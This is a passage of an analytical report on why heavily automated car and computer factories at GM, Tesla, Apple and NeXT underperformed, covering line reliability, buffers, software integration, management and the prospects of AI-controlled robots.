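Estimates of the cost of GM's automation drive range from $35 billion to $90 billion. They vary so widely partly because most cover more than automation.

The clearest statement of GM's spending comes from its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, in 1986 remarks quoted in the Tuck case. He said that GM had spent $45 billion on its automotive business since 1980 and planned capital spending of $34.7 billion for 1986 to 1989. The Tuck case describes the $45 billion as money spent "on automated factories", but Alan Smith was talking about the whole car business. The lowest figure cited for GM's automation spending looks like a rounding of the $34.7 billion, which was a plan for future investment of all kinds.

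Weber's figure of $40 billion also covers all capital spending, including new plants in the United States and Canada. According to the Tuck case, GM's plan cost $40 billion to $45 billion, most of which went to factory automation, although the plan also covered new car models. The case lists spending on "new technology and automation" of $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985.

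Those annual figures probably include ordinary tooling and the cost of introducing new models as well as automation. They total $25 billion over three years, enough to build 50 plants at Hamtramck's price, but Weber lists only nine new plants in the United States and Canada for the entire decade, two of them joint ventures.

The $90 billion figure is harder to trace. Alan Smith's two amounts add up to $79.7 billion, so $90 billion would presumably cover nearly everything GM invested in its car business during the 1980s. None of these totals separates spending on robots from other investment.

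GM's capital spending paid for buildings, presses and new cars as well as robots, though writers often present the whole sum as the cost of a failed investment in robots. This limits what a forecaster can learn from the episode about the cost of automation. Alan Smith complained that GM's profits fell as its capital spending rose, and pointed out that $34.7 billion would have been enough to buy both Toyota and Nissan. That is strong evidence that GM invested badly and weaker evidence about the return on automation.

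### Tesla promises 5,000 cars a week

The Model 3 was Tesla's first attempt at a mass-market car. In an early 2017 shareholder letter quoted by Green Car Reports, Tesla planned to start production in July, exceed 5,000 cars a week in the fourth quarter, and reach 10,000 a week at some point in 2018. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2017 Update Letter* (2017) gave a slightly looser date for 5,000 a week, "at some point in 2017". In August, a few days after delivering the first cars, Tesla (2017) wrote that it was confident of reaching 5,000 a week by the end of the year.

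Tesla built a new body welding line and a multi-level final assembly line in Fremont, and new battery and drive unit lines at Gigafactory 1, its Nevada plant. It described the Fremont lines as dense and highly automated. Its engineers called the automation project "Alien Dreadnought", according to Business Standard. Musk predicted in October 2016 that the project would make the factory extraordinarily efficient, and in May 2017 he told investors that other carmakers would find it very difficult to copy.

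Tesla had also redesigned the car to suit the machines, as Binder expects the builders of automated industry to do. Final assembly took fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than on a conventional line. Every Model 3 used the same body frame, while the Model S had more than 80. Early Model 3s had fewer than 100 possible option combinations, compared with more than 1,500 for the Model S, and their wiring harness weighed half as much as the average. Simplifying the product was not enough by itself to make the automation work on the original schedule.

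Tesla first missed a Model 3 production target in the third quarter of 2017, when it planned to build just over 1,500 cars and built 260. In November, Tesla (2017) postponed its goal of building 5,000 a week to late in the first quarter of 2018. DW reported that Tesla also announced a quarterly loss of $619 million that day, its largest up to then.

According to Tesla's November letter, the stamping, paint, seat and drive unit lines had each reached a rate of more than 1,000 sets a week in short bursts. Battery packs, body welding and final assembly had reached about 500, a tenth of the goal, although the company said they were speeding up quickly. The main constraint was the line that packs battery cells into modules. Outside suppliers had built key parts of the first two of its four zones, and Tesla had to take over both zones and redesign much of them.

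Tesla kept postponing its Model 3 production targets. It aimed to make 2,500 cars a week by the end of March 2018 but reached 2,020 (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). It moved its target of 5,000 a week to the end of June. The company stopped the Model 3 line in late February and again in mid-April. Employees said the second stop would last four to five days (Jenkins, 2018, *Tesla Model 3 Production Temporarily Suspended for a Second Time*). Tesla planned about ten days of shutdowns that quarter and said it was using them to remove bottlenecks.

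In the last week of June 2018, Tesla built roughly 7,000 cars of all models. In July, it repeatedly built about 5,000 Model 3s a week alongside 2,000 of its other cars. It had therefore reached its first big target twelve months after starting production, about six months late. Fortune (2026) also dates this to the summer of 2018. Tesla postponed its plan to build 10,000 a week in 2018 to "sometime next year".

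Because of the delay, Tesla built only about 30% of the Model 3s that its original schedule implied for the first half of 2018. At 5,000 a week, the lines would have built 130,000 cars in those 26 weeks. They built 9,766 in the first quarter and about 28,600 in the second, a figure inferred from Tesla's third-quarter forecast and the percentage increase it expected. Tesla had paid for far more capacity than it could use, and it attributed the Model 3's negative gross margin in the first quarter to this low utilisation.

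### What Tesla took out and what it kept

On 13 April 2018, Musk told CBS that Tesla's factory had relied too heavily on robots and had got rid of a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work. In a tweet the same day, he called the excessive automation his own mistake and said that humans are underrated. He also blamed Tesla for putting too much new technology into the car at once.

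Tesla's official account was milder, which is not surprising in a letter to shareholders, who had paid for the machines. In the May letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" but said its automation had been very successful across most of Model 3 production. It had replaced machines with manual or partly automated work in parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials and two steps of final assembly. It called these changes temporary and intended to return to full automation.

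Some of the automation did tasks that didn't need a machine. On a call with investors in May, Musk said Tesla had automated "some pretty silly things". Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) gives the example of a machine nicknamed Fluffer Bot, which placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs.

The biggest change was a second final assembly line. In August, Tesla (2018) explained that its main line, GA3, relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring parts to the cars. The lifters were often out of order and the line was very crowded, so GA3 took much longer to speed up than Tesla had expected. Tesla quickly built another line, GA4, with a layout and processes similar to those for the older Model S and X. GA4 helped Tesla reach 5,000 cars a week while engineers kept fixing GA3, which the company expected to reach that rate by itself "very soon".

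GA4, Tesla's emergency line, allows an unusually good comparison because it built the same car at the same time as the more automated original line. Tesla said that quality and production cost were roughly equal on both. If so, the original line was no cheaper to run, at least in its first year, and the main drawback of the extra automation was lost time. The comparison isn't independent, because Tesla had an interest in reporting that GA4 was not inferior. But the company had even more reason to present the original line as a success, and it did not claim any saving from it.

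Automating final assembly also offered only small direct savings, since Tesla put the cost of that stage, excluding parts, at about 3% of the cost of a Model 3. Tesla also hoped to get more output from the same floor space, but a stoppage in final assembly held up everything the other stages produced.

Tesla kept most of its automation. In August 2018, stamping, body welding, painting, and the assembly of powertrains and battery packs were still highly automated. Tesla had said in May that machines in final assembly were joining the battery pack and drive unit to the body and installing seats, wheels and instrument panels. These were awkward jobs that strained workers. Fitting wheels by machine was already common in the 1990s, but automating seats and instrument panels went beyond what was common then.

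Tesla's retreat was much quicker than GM's and more selective. GM's internal reports showed no improvement in 1985, but its directors kept approving the spending. Tesla began to redesign its worst line within months of starting production, and Musk publicly changed course nine months after the first cars were built. The quick correction limited the damage. It also shows that Tesla still had people who could step in and do the work, which a fully automated economy would not have.

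### Other plants

Other attempts have left less evidence, including two outside the car industry, Foxconn's pledge to install a million robots and Adidas's Speedfactory shoe plants. In Business Standard, Max Warburton, a financial analyst who once researched car plants for a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named Volkswagen and GM among the companies that had tried to automate final assembly and failed. He said that German carmakers, traditionally the greatest enthusiasts for automation, had been reducing it in recent years. Warburton was criticising Tesla's strategy, but MacDuffie and Pil had seen a similar retreat in the 1990s.

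In a column for Assembly, the electronics specialist Jim Smith describes two failures in the computer industry. Apple opened a highly automated factory in Fremont in the late 1980s, promoted it as a model of modern assembly and closed it in 1992. Steve Jobs built another such factory for NeXT, the computer company he founded after leaving Apple, but NeXT sold far fewer computers than he had predicted. The factory ran at a tiny fraction of its capacity until NeXT left the hardware business.

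NeXT's failure was different from the others. Jim Smith blames the demand forecast rather than the machines. A company with too many workers can lay some off, but it can't easily recover what it paid for specialised equipment. The growth calculations leave out this risk because they assume that every machine has something useful to make.

Jim Smith also criticises GM for spending so much on automation at Saturn, the small-car brand it created in the 1980s, that the interest alone made a profit unlikely. Weber reports that Saturn's plant at Spring Hill, Tennessee, never came near its goal of 500,000 cars a year. But he says its main novelties were the partnership between managers and the union and the teams that chose their own equipment. So Saturn may be a poor example of overautomation, though critics sometimes treat it as one.

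GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, failed for a different reason. It opened in 1970 as the most automated car plant in the world. Machines did more than 90% of the body welding, compared with 20 to 40% in traditional plants, and 26 of its 75 automatic welding devices were robots. The plant could build more than 100 cars an hour, nearly twice the usual rate. The automation worked, according to Weber, but the plant still depended on its workers, and labour unrest soon led to repeated stoppages and a bitter strike.

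### Back on the same site in 2026

Detroit-Hamtramck is now called Factory Zero and builds electric trucks and SUVs. In June 2026 the technology site Ars Technica reported that GM had installed about 50 robot arms there to help attach parts during assembly. The arms come from the Japanese company FANUC. Slashdot's *GM Installs Robots At Flagship EV Factory After Laying Off 1,300 Workers* quotes the article.

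James Cotton, president of the union local at the plant, estimated the number after a tour, according to the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*. Assembly Magazine puts the total at more than 50 and reports that engineers are testing an AI system that monitors weld quality in the body shop. The new arms are collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people. They help attach body panels to vehicles moving down the line, so GM is again trying to automate the part of the factory where automation has had the least success.

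IBTimes UK's *Meet The 50 Robots That Replaced More Than 1,000 Factory Workers* goes too far in claiming that the machines took over the work of the people GM had laid off. That would mean each robot replaced more than 20 workers, whereas Binder's growth model assumes about four. The order of events also suggests another cause. GM permanently cut 1,200 jobs at the plant in October 2025 and laid off another 1,300 workers in March 2026, supposedly for a short time. It also scaled back its plans for electric vehicles and paused production more than once, and only then began to install the robots, according to Miami Herald's *GM Cut 1,000 Workers at Its EV Plant, Then Added Robots*. *Outrage as GM sidelines 1,000 workers at Detroit flagship plant* (McGiff, 2026) links the cuts to weak demand for electric vehicles.

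The union's more limited complaint fits this timeline. More than 1,000 of its members were still laid off when the robots arrived, and Cotton argues that GM could have brought some of them back to do the work. GM says the machines improve safety and ergonomics and that it is installing them alongside its workers.

GM's ambitions for Factory Zero are much smaller than those of the 1980s. It has not announced a lights-out goal or a date by which robots should run production, and fifty arms are few next to the 260 robots the plant had in 1985. Their success would show that robots can do some jobs on a moving line, but it would be little evidence of whether a factory can run without people.

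Other companies have larger plans. Hyundai intends to use humanoid robots at its electric vehicle plant in Georgia by 2028. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk said that "low production" would begin by 2025 to supply Tesla's own factories, and that he hoped "high production" would follow in 2026. Fortune mentioned the Model 3 delay when it reported those dates in January 2026.

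Musk's 2018 comments on automation were also back in the news in June 2026, but he had not made a new admission. Lee, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, was summarising a TechRadar article about what Musk said at a shareholder meeting in June 2018 and afterwards. Musk had said that automation sometimes made Tesla less productive, and that a key mistake was giving robots tasks that people find easy. Lee's examples of such tasks are fitting flexible trim and hoses during final assembly. Tesla's plans for Optimus suggest that Musk has not given up on automating this work.

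The table compares the episodes whose plans and results are best documented.

| Episode | Promised | Built | Shortfall | Reversed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Saginaw | 4,000 robots, announced in 1982; later a lights-out axle plant | More than 50 robots and 42 hourly workers; $52 million of equipment | Never ran lights-out; first parts for cars on sale in 1988 | Closed in August 1992 | Some techniques, at other GM plants |
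| GM, Detroit-Hamtramck | Better cars, made more cheaply and in greater volume | 260 robots and 50 guided vehicles; about $500 million; opened in 1985 | Half of capacity a year after opening | No clear record for this plant | The plant, now Factory Zero |
| Tesla, Model 3 | 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 | Dense, automated lines in Fremont and Nevada | About six months late; about 30% of planned output in the first half of 2018 | Conveyor network, parts of the battery module line and two assembly steps; second, simpler assembly line added | Automated stamping, welding, painting, and powertrain and battery pack assembly |
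| Apple, Fremont | A model of modern assembly | Highly automated computer factory, late 1980s | No figures | Closed in 1992 | Nothing on record |
| NeXT | Output to match very optimistic sales forecasts | Highly automated computer factory | Machines ran at a tiny fraction of capacity | Company left the hardware business | Nothing on record |
| GM, Factory Zero, 2026 | Better safety and ergonomics; no lights-out goal | About 50 collaborative robots | Too early to judge | Nothing so far | Robots working beside people |

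## Why did the heavily automated lines fail?

The heavily automated lines at GM and Tesla failed for several reasons. Robots handled some parts poorly, small faults stopped whole lines, and equipment from different suppliers didn't work together. Managers automated jobs before engineers had settled how to do them, and the staff weren't ready to run the machines. Critics usually treat one of these reasons as the whole explanation, but forecasters need to distinguish them because AI that could guide a robot's hand well would remove only some of them.

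### Parts that bend and parts that vary

The machine that placed fibreglass mats on Tesla's battery packs shows how a robot can fail at a simple job. It used a vision system to find the mats, which are soft and have no firm edge to grip. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that the machine often failed to pick up a mat, or put it in a random place, so the line kept breaking down. He thought human hands were far better at the job.

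Rigid parts can cause trouble too if they differ slightly from one another. Warburton and his colleague Toni Sacconaghi at the investment firm Bernstein believed this was why Tesla could not automate final assembly. In a note quoted in Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot" by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018), they wrote that a robot can tighten every bolt to the same torque but doesn't detect a crooked thread, a bolt that doesn't quite fit or a seal with a defect. A worker feels the thread catch, backs the bolt out and tries again.

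Events at Fremont partly support them. In July, Fortune (2018) summarised New York Times reporting from inside the plant that robots were bad at bolting down seats and connecting their wiring, so people took over. Two months earlier, Tesla had listed seat installation among the successes of its automation.

Wiring is likely to remain difficult to automate. Harbour and Schmidt expect electric and self-driving cars to need longer and heavier wire harnesses because these cars transmit more data. They think automating the job would require a different design, perhaps one that sends signals wirelessly.

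The precision of parts also depends on who makes them. *Point/Counterpoint*, a debate about car plants in a management journal, cites a 1990 Swedish study in which the precision of Volvo's and Toyota's body components differed by a factor of about ten. Workers can compensate for a loose fit, but a robot that repeats one motion needs accurate parts. Some failures that look like a robot's lack of skill may therefore be caused by inaccurate parts from a supplier or the press shop.

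### How small faults stop a whole line

A long production line can perform badly even if each machine is reliable. If 100 stations run in series with nothing stored between them, a fault at one stops the whole line, because the stations after it run out of work and those before it have nowhere to put their finished units. If each station is available 99% of the time, and faults occur independently, all 100 are available together only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. At 99.9% each, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 90%. For a single station, the difference is only about 13 minutes of downtime a day, from about 14 minutes at 99% to about a minute and a half at 99.9%.

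This formula assumes that machines can break down while the line is standing still. Many faults, such as a dropped part or a jammed feeder, happen only while the line is running. If all faults were like this, each station would cause about one minute of stoppage for every 100 minutes that the line runs, and 100 stations would cause about 100 minutes, so the line would run half the time rather than 37%. At 99.9% availability per station, the two methods give nearly the same result.

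Under either formula, engineers can spend weeks repairing a line and improve its availability only a little. Under the first, perfecting a single station raises availability from 36.6% to 37.0%, and bringing 50 of the 100 stations up to 99.9% raises it only to 58%.

Tesla's battery pack line seems to have behaved this way. On the May 2018 call, Musk reported a sustained rate of more than 3,000 packs a week and one peak hour that would have given about 5,000 a week if it had continued. The equipment could run at the planned speed but did so only about 60% of the time, and Musk expected to spend a month or two improving uptime. A line of 100 stations, each available 99.5% of the time, would also reach about 60%. The peak hour may have been lucky, so the true gap could be smaller.

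GM's Detroit-Hamtramck plant had no protection against such faults. When a welding machine stopped, so did the entire line, according to Paul Ingrassia and Joseph White's 1994 book *Comeback*, which Morris quotes at length in *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated*. Ingrassia and White blamed GM for leaving out redundant equipment that could have taken over from machines during debugging. Tesla's crowded main assembly line had a similar weakness in its robotic lifters.

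Recovery time matters as much as how often faults happen. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel et al., 2025) estimates that people needed about six minutes on average to restart a warehouse line after an early AI-guided picking robot failed. Suppose each of 100 stations does one operation a minute, and each failure stops the line for six minutes.

| Operations that succeed | Minutes of work between one station's failures | Share of time the line runs |
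|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 94% |

A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 looks impressive in a demonstration but would be useless on this line. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, developers of picking robots found going from 99% to 99.99% almost as hard as reaching 99%. Faster recovery is an alternative to higher reliability. If the robot noticed and corrected each mistake in 36 seconds, a 99.9% success rate would also keep the line running 94% of the time.

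### What buffers change

A buffer is a stock of part-finished units between two sections of a line. When one section stops, the section after it can keep working until that stock runs out, and the section before it can keep working until the buffer between them is full.

If an engineer divides the 100 stations at 99% into ten groups of ten, with large buffers between the groups, each group stops only when one of its own stations fails. Each group then runs about 90% of the time, and the whole line comes close to 90% without any improvement to the machines. With smaller buffers, the line runs between 37% and 90% of the time, depending on how long the stock lasts compared with a typical stoppage. To cover ten-minute stoppages at one car a minute, the nine gaps between groups would need about 90 unfinished cars in total, and about as many empty places so that each group could keep working when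 the next one stopped.

The other remedy is to install spare machines. If every station has two machines, each available 99% of the time, both machines at a given station are down only 0.01% of the time. The line then runs 99% of the time, but the factory contains twice as many machines.

Tesla wanted as little inventory as possible. On the May call, Musk called reducing work in process one of the keys to using capital efficiently, and JB Straubel, another executive, wanted every shop on the same shifts so that inventory would not pile up between them. They were talking about inventory between shops rather than between stations, so their remarks are evidence of Tesla's aims, not of how much inventory its lines held. Musk also believed that speed and density were the way to manufacture efficiently, and a dense line has little room for buffers.

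Toyota also keeps stocks low, but it has people to respond to faults. Mark Graban, a consultant who promotes Toyota's methods, describes the system in Lean Blog's *Toyota vs. Tesla*. When a worker signals a problem, a team leader arrives within seconds and tries to solve it within the cycle time. The line stops only if that fails. For this, Toyota has about one team leader for every eight workers. A lights-out factory with small buffers would have neither spare stock to absorb faults nor people to respond to them.

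Less automated lines are easier to speed up. According to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, Musk said Tesla could raise output of the Model S and X simply by adding labour hours.

### Controls that nobody had tested together

Tesla's first serious delay, on the battery module line, had little to do with dexterity. In *TSLA Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Musk blamed the trouble in the line's second zone on a subcontractor hired for systems integration, the work of making machines, controls and software operate together. He said Tesla had only recently discovered how badly the work had gone. Tesla then redesigned the zone and rewrote all the software. Fortune (2017) quotes Musk's claim that Tesla did 20 to 30 "man years" of software work in four weeks. That is probably an exaggeration, but the scale of the rewrite shows that the original software was far from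 working.

GM had similar trouble three decades earlier. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* cites the automotive analyst Maryann Keller, who saw lines at Hamtramck stop for hours while technicians debugged software. The computers also sent wrong instructions, so machines fitted body parts to the wrong cars. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reports that Roger Smith conceded in November 1986 that software had been a problem. GM was also developing a standard to let machines from different makers communicate, but the University of Texas web pages report that this was progressing much more slowly than planned.

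Integrating robots into a factory is still expensive. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that fitting a new and unusual body-welding line into an existing car plant costs four to six times as much as the robots. For a standard design, the extra cost is only about 70% of the robots' price. They add that most companies don't build a physical mock-up to test the system before installation.

The gap between the two estimates suggests that an industrial explosion could avoid part of this problem. GM and Tesla were each building something for the first time, but builders who copied one proven factory many times would pay for most of the integration only once.

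Integration problems also tend to be fixable with engineering work. By May 2018, the fully automated fourth zone of Tesla's module line could supply more than 3,000 cars a week. Doug Field, Tesla's engineering chief, said software changes had often produced large gains without new hardware. In three weeks, the time to make a battery pack had dropped from seven hours to no more than 70 minutes. Musk concluded that a really great production system is mainly a software problem, a view that favored Tesla, since he also said it was far better at software than other carmakers.

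### Automating an unsettled process

Warburton's second explanation for Tesla's trouble came from Toyota-style lean production, which holds that a company should make a process stable before automating it. Builder's *Humans Are Underrated* quotes his warning that a company that automates first "gets automated errors". A person who keeps finding that a part doesn't fit will probably complain, but a robot may repeat the mistake on every car until someone notices.

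The fibreglass mats are an example of a step that Tesla automated but didn't need. Its engineers tested a car without them and found no change in cabin noise. Musk described another unnecessary step on the same call. Every battery pack had a hole for the front motor, so on rear-wheel-drive cars Tesla punched the hole and then covered it with a plate. This added a part, a manufacturing step and something else that could fail. Tesla had simplified the Model 3 a great deal, but Musk still thought it could have been much easier to build.

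Ingrassia and White criticised GM for betting its Hamtramck plant's entire production on new automation working at once, instead of adding a few robots at a time. Toyota had already learned this lesson. Morris reports an account by Jeffrey Liker, who wrote *The Toyota Way*, of how Toyota suffered in the late 1970s after investing too much in automation too quickly.

Harbour and Schmidt hold a related view but emphasize design. They believe that companies have already automated most of the car-plant tasks that can be automated, so the next large gain has to come from new processes. Their example is the paint shop at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where more than 100 robots do the work people used to do, in much the same order. A car still travels four miles and takes 12 hours to get through. A film that workers or machines could bake onto the body might remove most of those steps.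 Binder's reply to the dexterity problem, that engineers could redesign production around machines, is similar, but Harbour and Schmidt expect people to do the inventing.

The rule of stabilising a process before automating it poses a difficulty for forecasts of very fast growth. If industrial capacity doubled every year, half of it would always be less than a year old, and few processes would have had long to settle. Copying a proven design would help, but only while builders kept making the same thing.

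### Bernstein's sums

Warburton and Sacconaghi also doubted that automating final assembly would save money even if it worked. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* reproduces their calculation. If final assembly takes ten hours of labour per car and Tesla automates half of it, it saves $150 at $30 an hour. But it needs a skilled engineer at $100 an hour to program and maintain the robots, which reduces the saving to $50. The equipment costs an extra $4,000 for each car of yearly capacity, or about $570 a car over seven years of production. Automating therefore adds roughly $520 to the cost of each car.

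This estimate came from outsiders who acknowledged that they had no access to the plant, and it depends on their assumption that the engineer spends one hour on each car. Musk's experience with the mats suggests the assumption was plausible, since the engineers who kept that machine running around the clock cost far more than placing the mats by hand would have. Tesla's finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, disputed the broader criticism and claimed that depreciation at 5,000 cars a week would be well below $2,000 a car, which he thought was lower than at most competitors. Neither side's figures settled the matter, and Tesla later reported roughly equal production costs on its original line and on the simpler line it added.

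The calculation still helps show what AI would change. If AI did all the engineer's work for free, the saving would return to $150 a car, but automation would still lose about $420 a car. Capital cost more than skilled labour in this calculation. Automating half of final assembly would break even only if the equipment became much cheaper or wages rose to about $114 an hour.

In an economy without workers, there are no wages to compare with the cost of equipment, so a forecast depends on how much equipment each unit of output needs. Warburton and Sacconaghi estimated that Tesla spent about twice as much per unit of capacity as an ordinary carmaker. If every industry needed twice as much equipment to do without workers, Binder's growth rate would fall by at least half.

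### Staff, training and management

Many people who study Toyota think GM's real mistake was buying machines instead of changing how it ran its factories. They think Smith learned the wrong lesson from the visit to Toyota that Armstrong and Shah describe.

Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, warned that GM was overloading its Hamtramck plant with untested automation and a new workforce at the same time, according to Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016). When a machine broke down, the workers could only wait while managers called in technicians from the robots' supplier, according to Ingrassia and White. The plant also checked quality with television cameras, computers and laser measurement, as University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Hardware* describes. These systems produced the data that nobody had time to read.

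NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota, is the critics' main evidence. According to University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*, a student project based on press reports, Toyota's managers at NUMMI reduced the number of job categories, organised workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line, while managers at other GM plants dismissed these practices as irrelevant. In 1986, The Christian Science Monitor described NUMMI as relatively low-tech and reported that it had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country. Two of GM's newest and most automated plants were less productive than many of its American rivals' older factories.

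The comparison is imperfect because NUMMI built a version of the Toyota Corolla, while Hamtramck built Cadillacs. *Point/Counterpoint* raises the same objection to comparing NUMMI with Volvo's plant at Uddevalla in Sweden, arguing that NUMMI's workers would have seemed much less productive if they had had to assemble Volvos. Output per worker depends on the design of the car, the precision of its parts and how much of its capacity the plant uses, none of which line workers control.

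Hamtramck's recovery is better evidence, because the plant stayed the same. Its manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. He gave more credit to involving employees, who reduced defects per car by 73% between 1986 and 1991. IndustryWeek was giving the plant an award, so its account is flattering. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing machines, involving workers or five years of practice.

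### Did more automation go with better results?

MIT's International Assembly Plant Study, the source of MacDuffie and Pil's survey, allows a test across many plants. The table combines the study's data on automation with hours of labour per car from MacDuffie and Pil's *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*.

| Plants | Production steps automated, 1989 and 1993–94 | Robots for each car built per hour, 1993–94 | Labour hours per car, 1989 and 1993–94 |
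|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 39%, 36% | 6.8 | 16.8, 16.2 |
| US-owned, in North America | 34%, 35% | 3.2 | 24.9, 21.7 |
| In Europe | 26%, 32% | 3.6 | 36.9, 25.3 |

By 1993–94, American and Japanese plants had automated almost the same share of their work, but American plants still needed a third more labour per car, so the amount of automation can't explain the gap. American plants cut their labour hours by 13% with hardly any increase in automation. European plants automated more and improved most, though they had started far behind. The automation shares cover only the plants that took part in both rounds of the study, while the other figures cover all plants, so small differences mean little.

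Differences within regions were even larger. The best European plant needed a third of the labour of the worst, and the best Japanese plant had a fifth of the defects of the worst. MacDuffie and Pil attribute this mainly to differences in individual companies' capabilities. That supports the critics who blame management, although it doesn't show which management practices mattered.

The survey contradicts the claim by Bernstein's Warburton that automation was "statistically inversely correlated to quality". MacDuffie and Pil found no relationship in 1989, but in 1993–94 they found that more automated plants had fewer defects, even after allowing for work practices, scale, the complexity of the products and the age of the designs. They suspect that companies had learned to use their machines and had removed the ones that broke down too often. Better-run companies may also have bought more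 robots.

Warburton and Sacconaghi also attributed Tesla's squeaks, wind noise and loose trim to its robots. But Graban cites a 2017 Reuters report in which employees said inspectors had found defects in more than 90% of the Model S and X cars they checked after assembly. Tesla built those cars on its less automated lines. Reuters could not verify the figure, and Tesla replied that most of the defects were minor and took minutes to fix. Still, robots in final assembly can't have been the only source of Tesla's quality problems.

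MacDuffie and Pil also found that plants combining robots with teams, problem-solving groups and extensive training gained more than the sum of the separate effects of robots and work practices. Japanese plants had those practices long before they had programmable robots, which fits the advice to organise first and automate later. But Japanese plants as a group had about twice as many robots for their output as American plants in 1993–94, so Japanese carmakers in general did not succeed by using fewer robots, even if Toyota's plants are less automated than American ones, as Graban writes.

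This evidence does not test heavily automated final assembly, because the survey included almost no such lines. The average plant had automated six assembly steps. MacDuffie and Pil do list companies that tried heavy automation. Fiat advertised its Cassino plant as one of the most automated in the world, then moved away from automated assembly at its next plant, Melfi. Nissan designed its Kyushu assembly area for extensive automation but seemed unlikely to install all of it. Toyota experimented with advanced automation at its Tahara plant in the mid-1980s and later gave it less emphasis at two other sites.

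Toyota's experience is the hardest to explain if management was decisive. Toyota had the training, stable processes and teams that GM lacked, and it still cut back automation in final assembly. Good management may be enough to make robots profitable in welding and painting, but in final assembly the work itself was a separate obstacle. According to MacDuffie and Pil, the companies concluded that large increases in assembly automation were not cost-effective, which leaves open whether such increases were possible at a higher cost.

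### Sorting the causes

The order of Tesla's bottlenecks helps separate the causes. The module line held back production for months, mainly because of poor integration. Once Tesla had largely fixed the line, the lifters and final assembly became the constraint. Robots with human dexterity would have helped with the second bottleneck but done little for the first. There is no record of a similar sequence at GM, where the evidence points to software and staffing at least as strongly as to the difficulty of the tasks.

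The table groups the causes by the kind of remedy each needs, and two of the choices are debatable. It lists the unread data at Hamtramck under engineering because reading measurements and adjusting machines is engineering work that software could do, though the lapse also looks like a failure of organisation. It lists missing buffers and spare machines under physical supply because adding them takes floor space, stock and equipment, though leaving them out was partly a design error.

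| Cause | Evidence | Who stresses it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that bend or vary slightly | Mats and seats at Tesla | Bernstein's analysts; Harbour and Schmidt on wiring | Perception and manipulation |
| Imprecise parts from suppliers or other shops | Volvo's body components compared with Toyota's | *Point/Counterpoint* | Organisation and physical supply |
| Frequent small faults along a line | Tesla's pack line and robotic lifters | Musk, on uptime | Engineering and debugging |
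| Too few buffers or spare machines | Hamtramck | Ingrassia and White | Organisation and physical supply |
| Controls and software not tested together | Tesla's module line; Hamtramck | Musk; Roger Smith, in part | Engineering and debugging |
| Automating an unstable process or a poor design | Tesla's mats and covered hole; Hamtramck | Bernstein's analysts; Harbour and Schmidt | Engineering and debugging |
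| Monitoring data that nobody read | Hamtramck | University of Texas | Engineering and debugging |
| Untrained staff and dependence on outside technicians | Hamtramck, compared with NUMMI | Toyota-minded critics such as Uchikawa and Graban | Organisation and physical supply |

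## Can AI-controlled robots now do the work that defeated earlier ones?

Better software engineering or management might have prevented many of the failures at GM and Tesla, and forecasters expect AI to supply both. Soft mats, seat wiring and crooked threads pose a different problem, because the machine has to find, hold and place the part. Robots that learn their movements now do some of this work in a few factories. Most are slower than people, each does a narrow job, and nearly all published figures come from companies that make or use them.

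### How learned control differs from a programmed arm

A programmed arm repeats movements that an engineer worked out in advance, so it works only if every part arrives in the same place and at the same angle. Arranging this usually costs more than the robot, according to Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*. Parts that vary are therefore a problem. Castings leave a foundry with different amounts of excess metal, so people still grind them clean despite the heat, noise and silica dust. Fabric has no fixed shape, and some manufacturers stiffen it with chemicals so that robots can handle it like sheet metal.

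A robot foundation model is a neural network that produces a robot's movements. Developers first train it on broad data (pretraining), then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). These examples often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the movements.

Epoch AI reviewed the abilities of autonomous robots in 2026 and found that developers use several kinds of broad data. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build on models that already connect images with text. The company 1X derives movements from a model that generates video, Skild AI trains on simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI uses recordings of real robots.

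Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, introduced the first version of its control system in *Helix*. In that version, one network slowly interprets the scene and the instruction, while another sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. In the next version, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast network controls the whole body, from the legs to individual fingers. It receives images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and the positions of the robot's joints.

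With learned control, a robot keeps using new camera images to guide its hand after a movement has begun. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes a robot that adjusts partway through a movement if a package shifts or a grasp goes slightly wrong. Cameras alone are not the advance, since Tesla's mat machine also had a vision system.

Broad training also seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and Epoch AI reports that a fine-tuned foundation model matched or beat single-task networks on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence retrained its π0.5 model with different parts of the data left out. In familiar settings, the robot succeeded in 83% of tests when trained on all the data, but in 57% when trained without recordings from robots in many other homes. The loss was larger in unfamiliar settings, where the share of instructions the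 robot followed fell from 94% to 33%.

### Epoch AI's review, task by task

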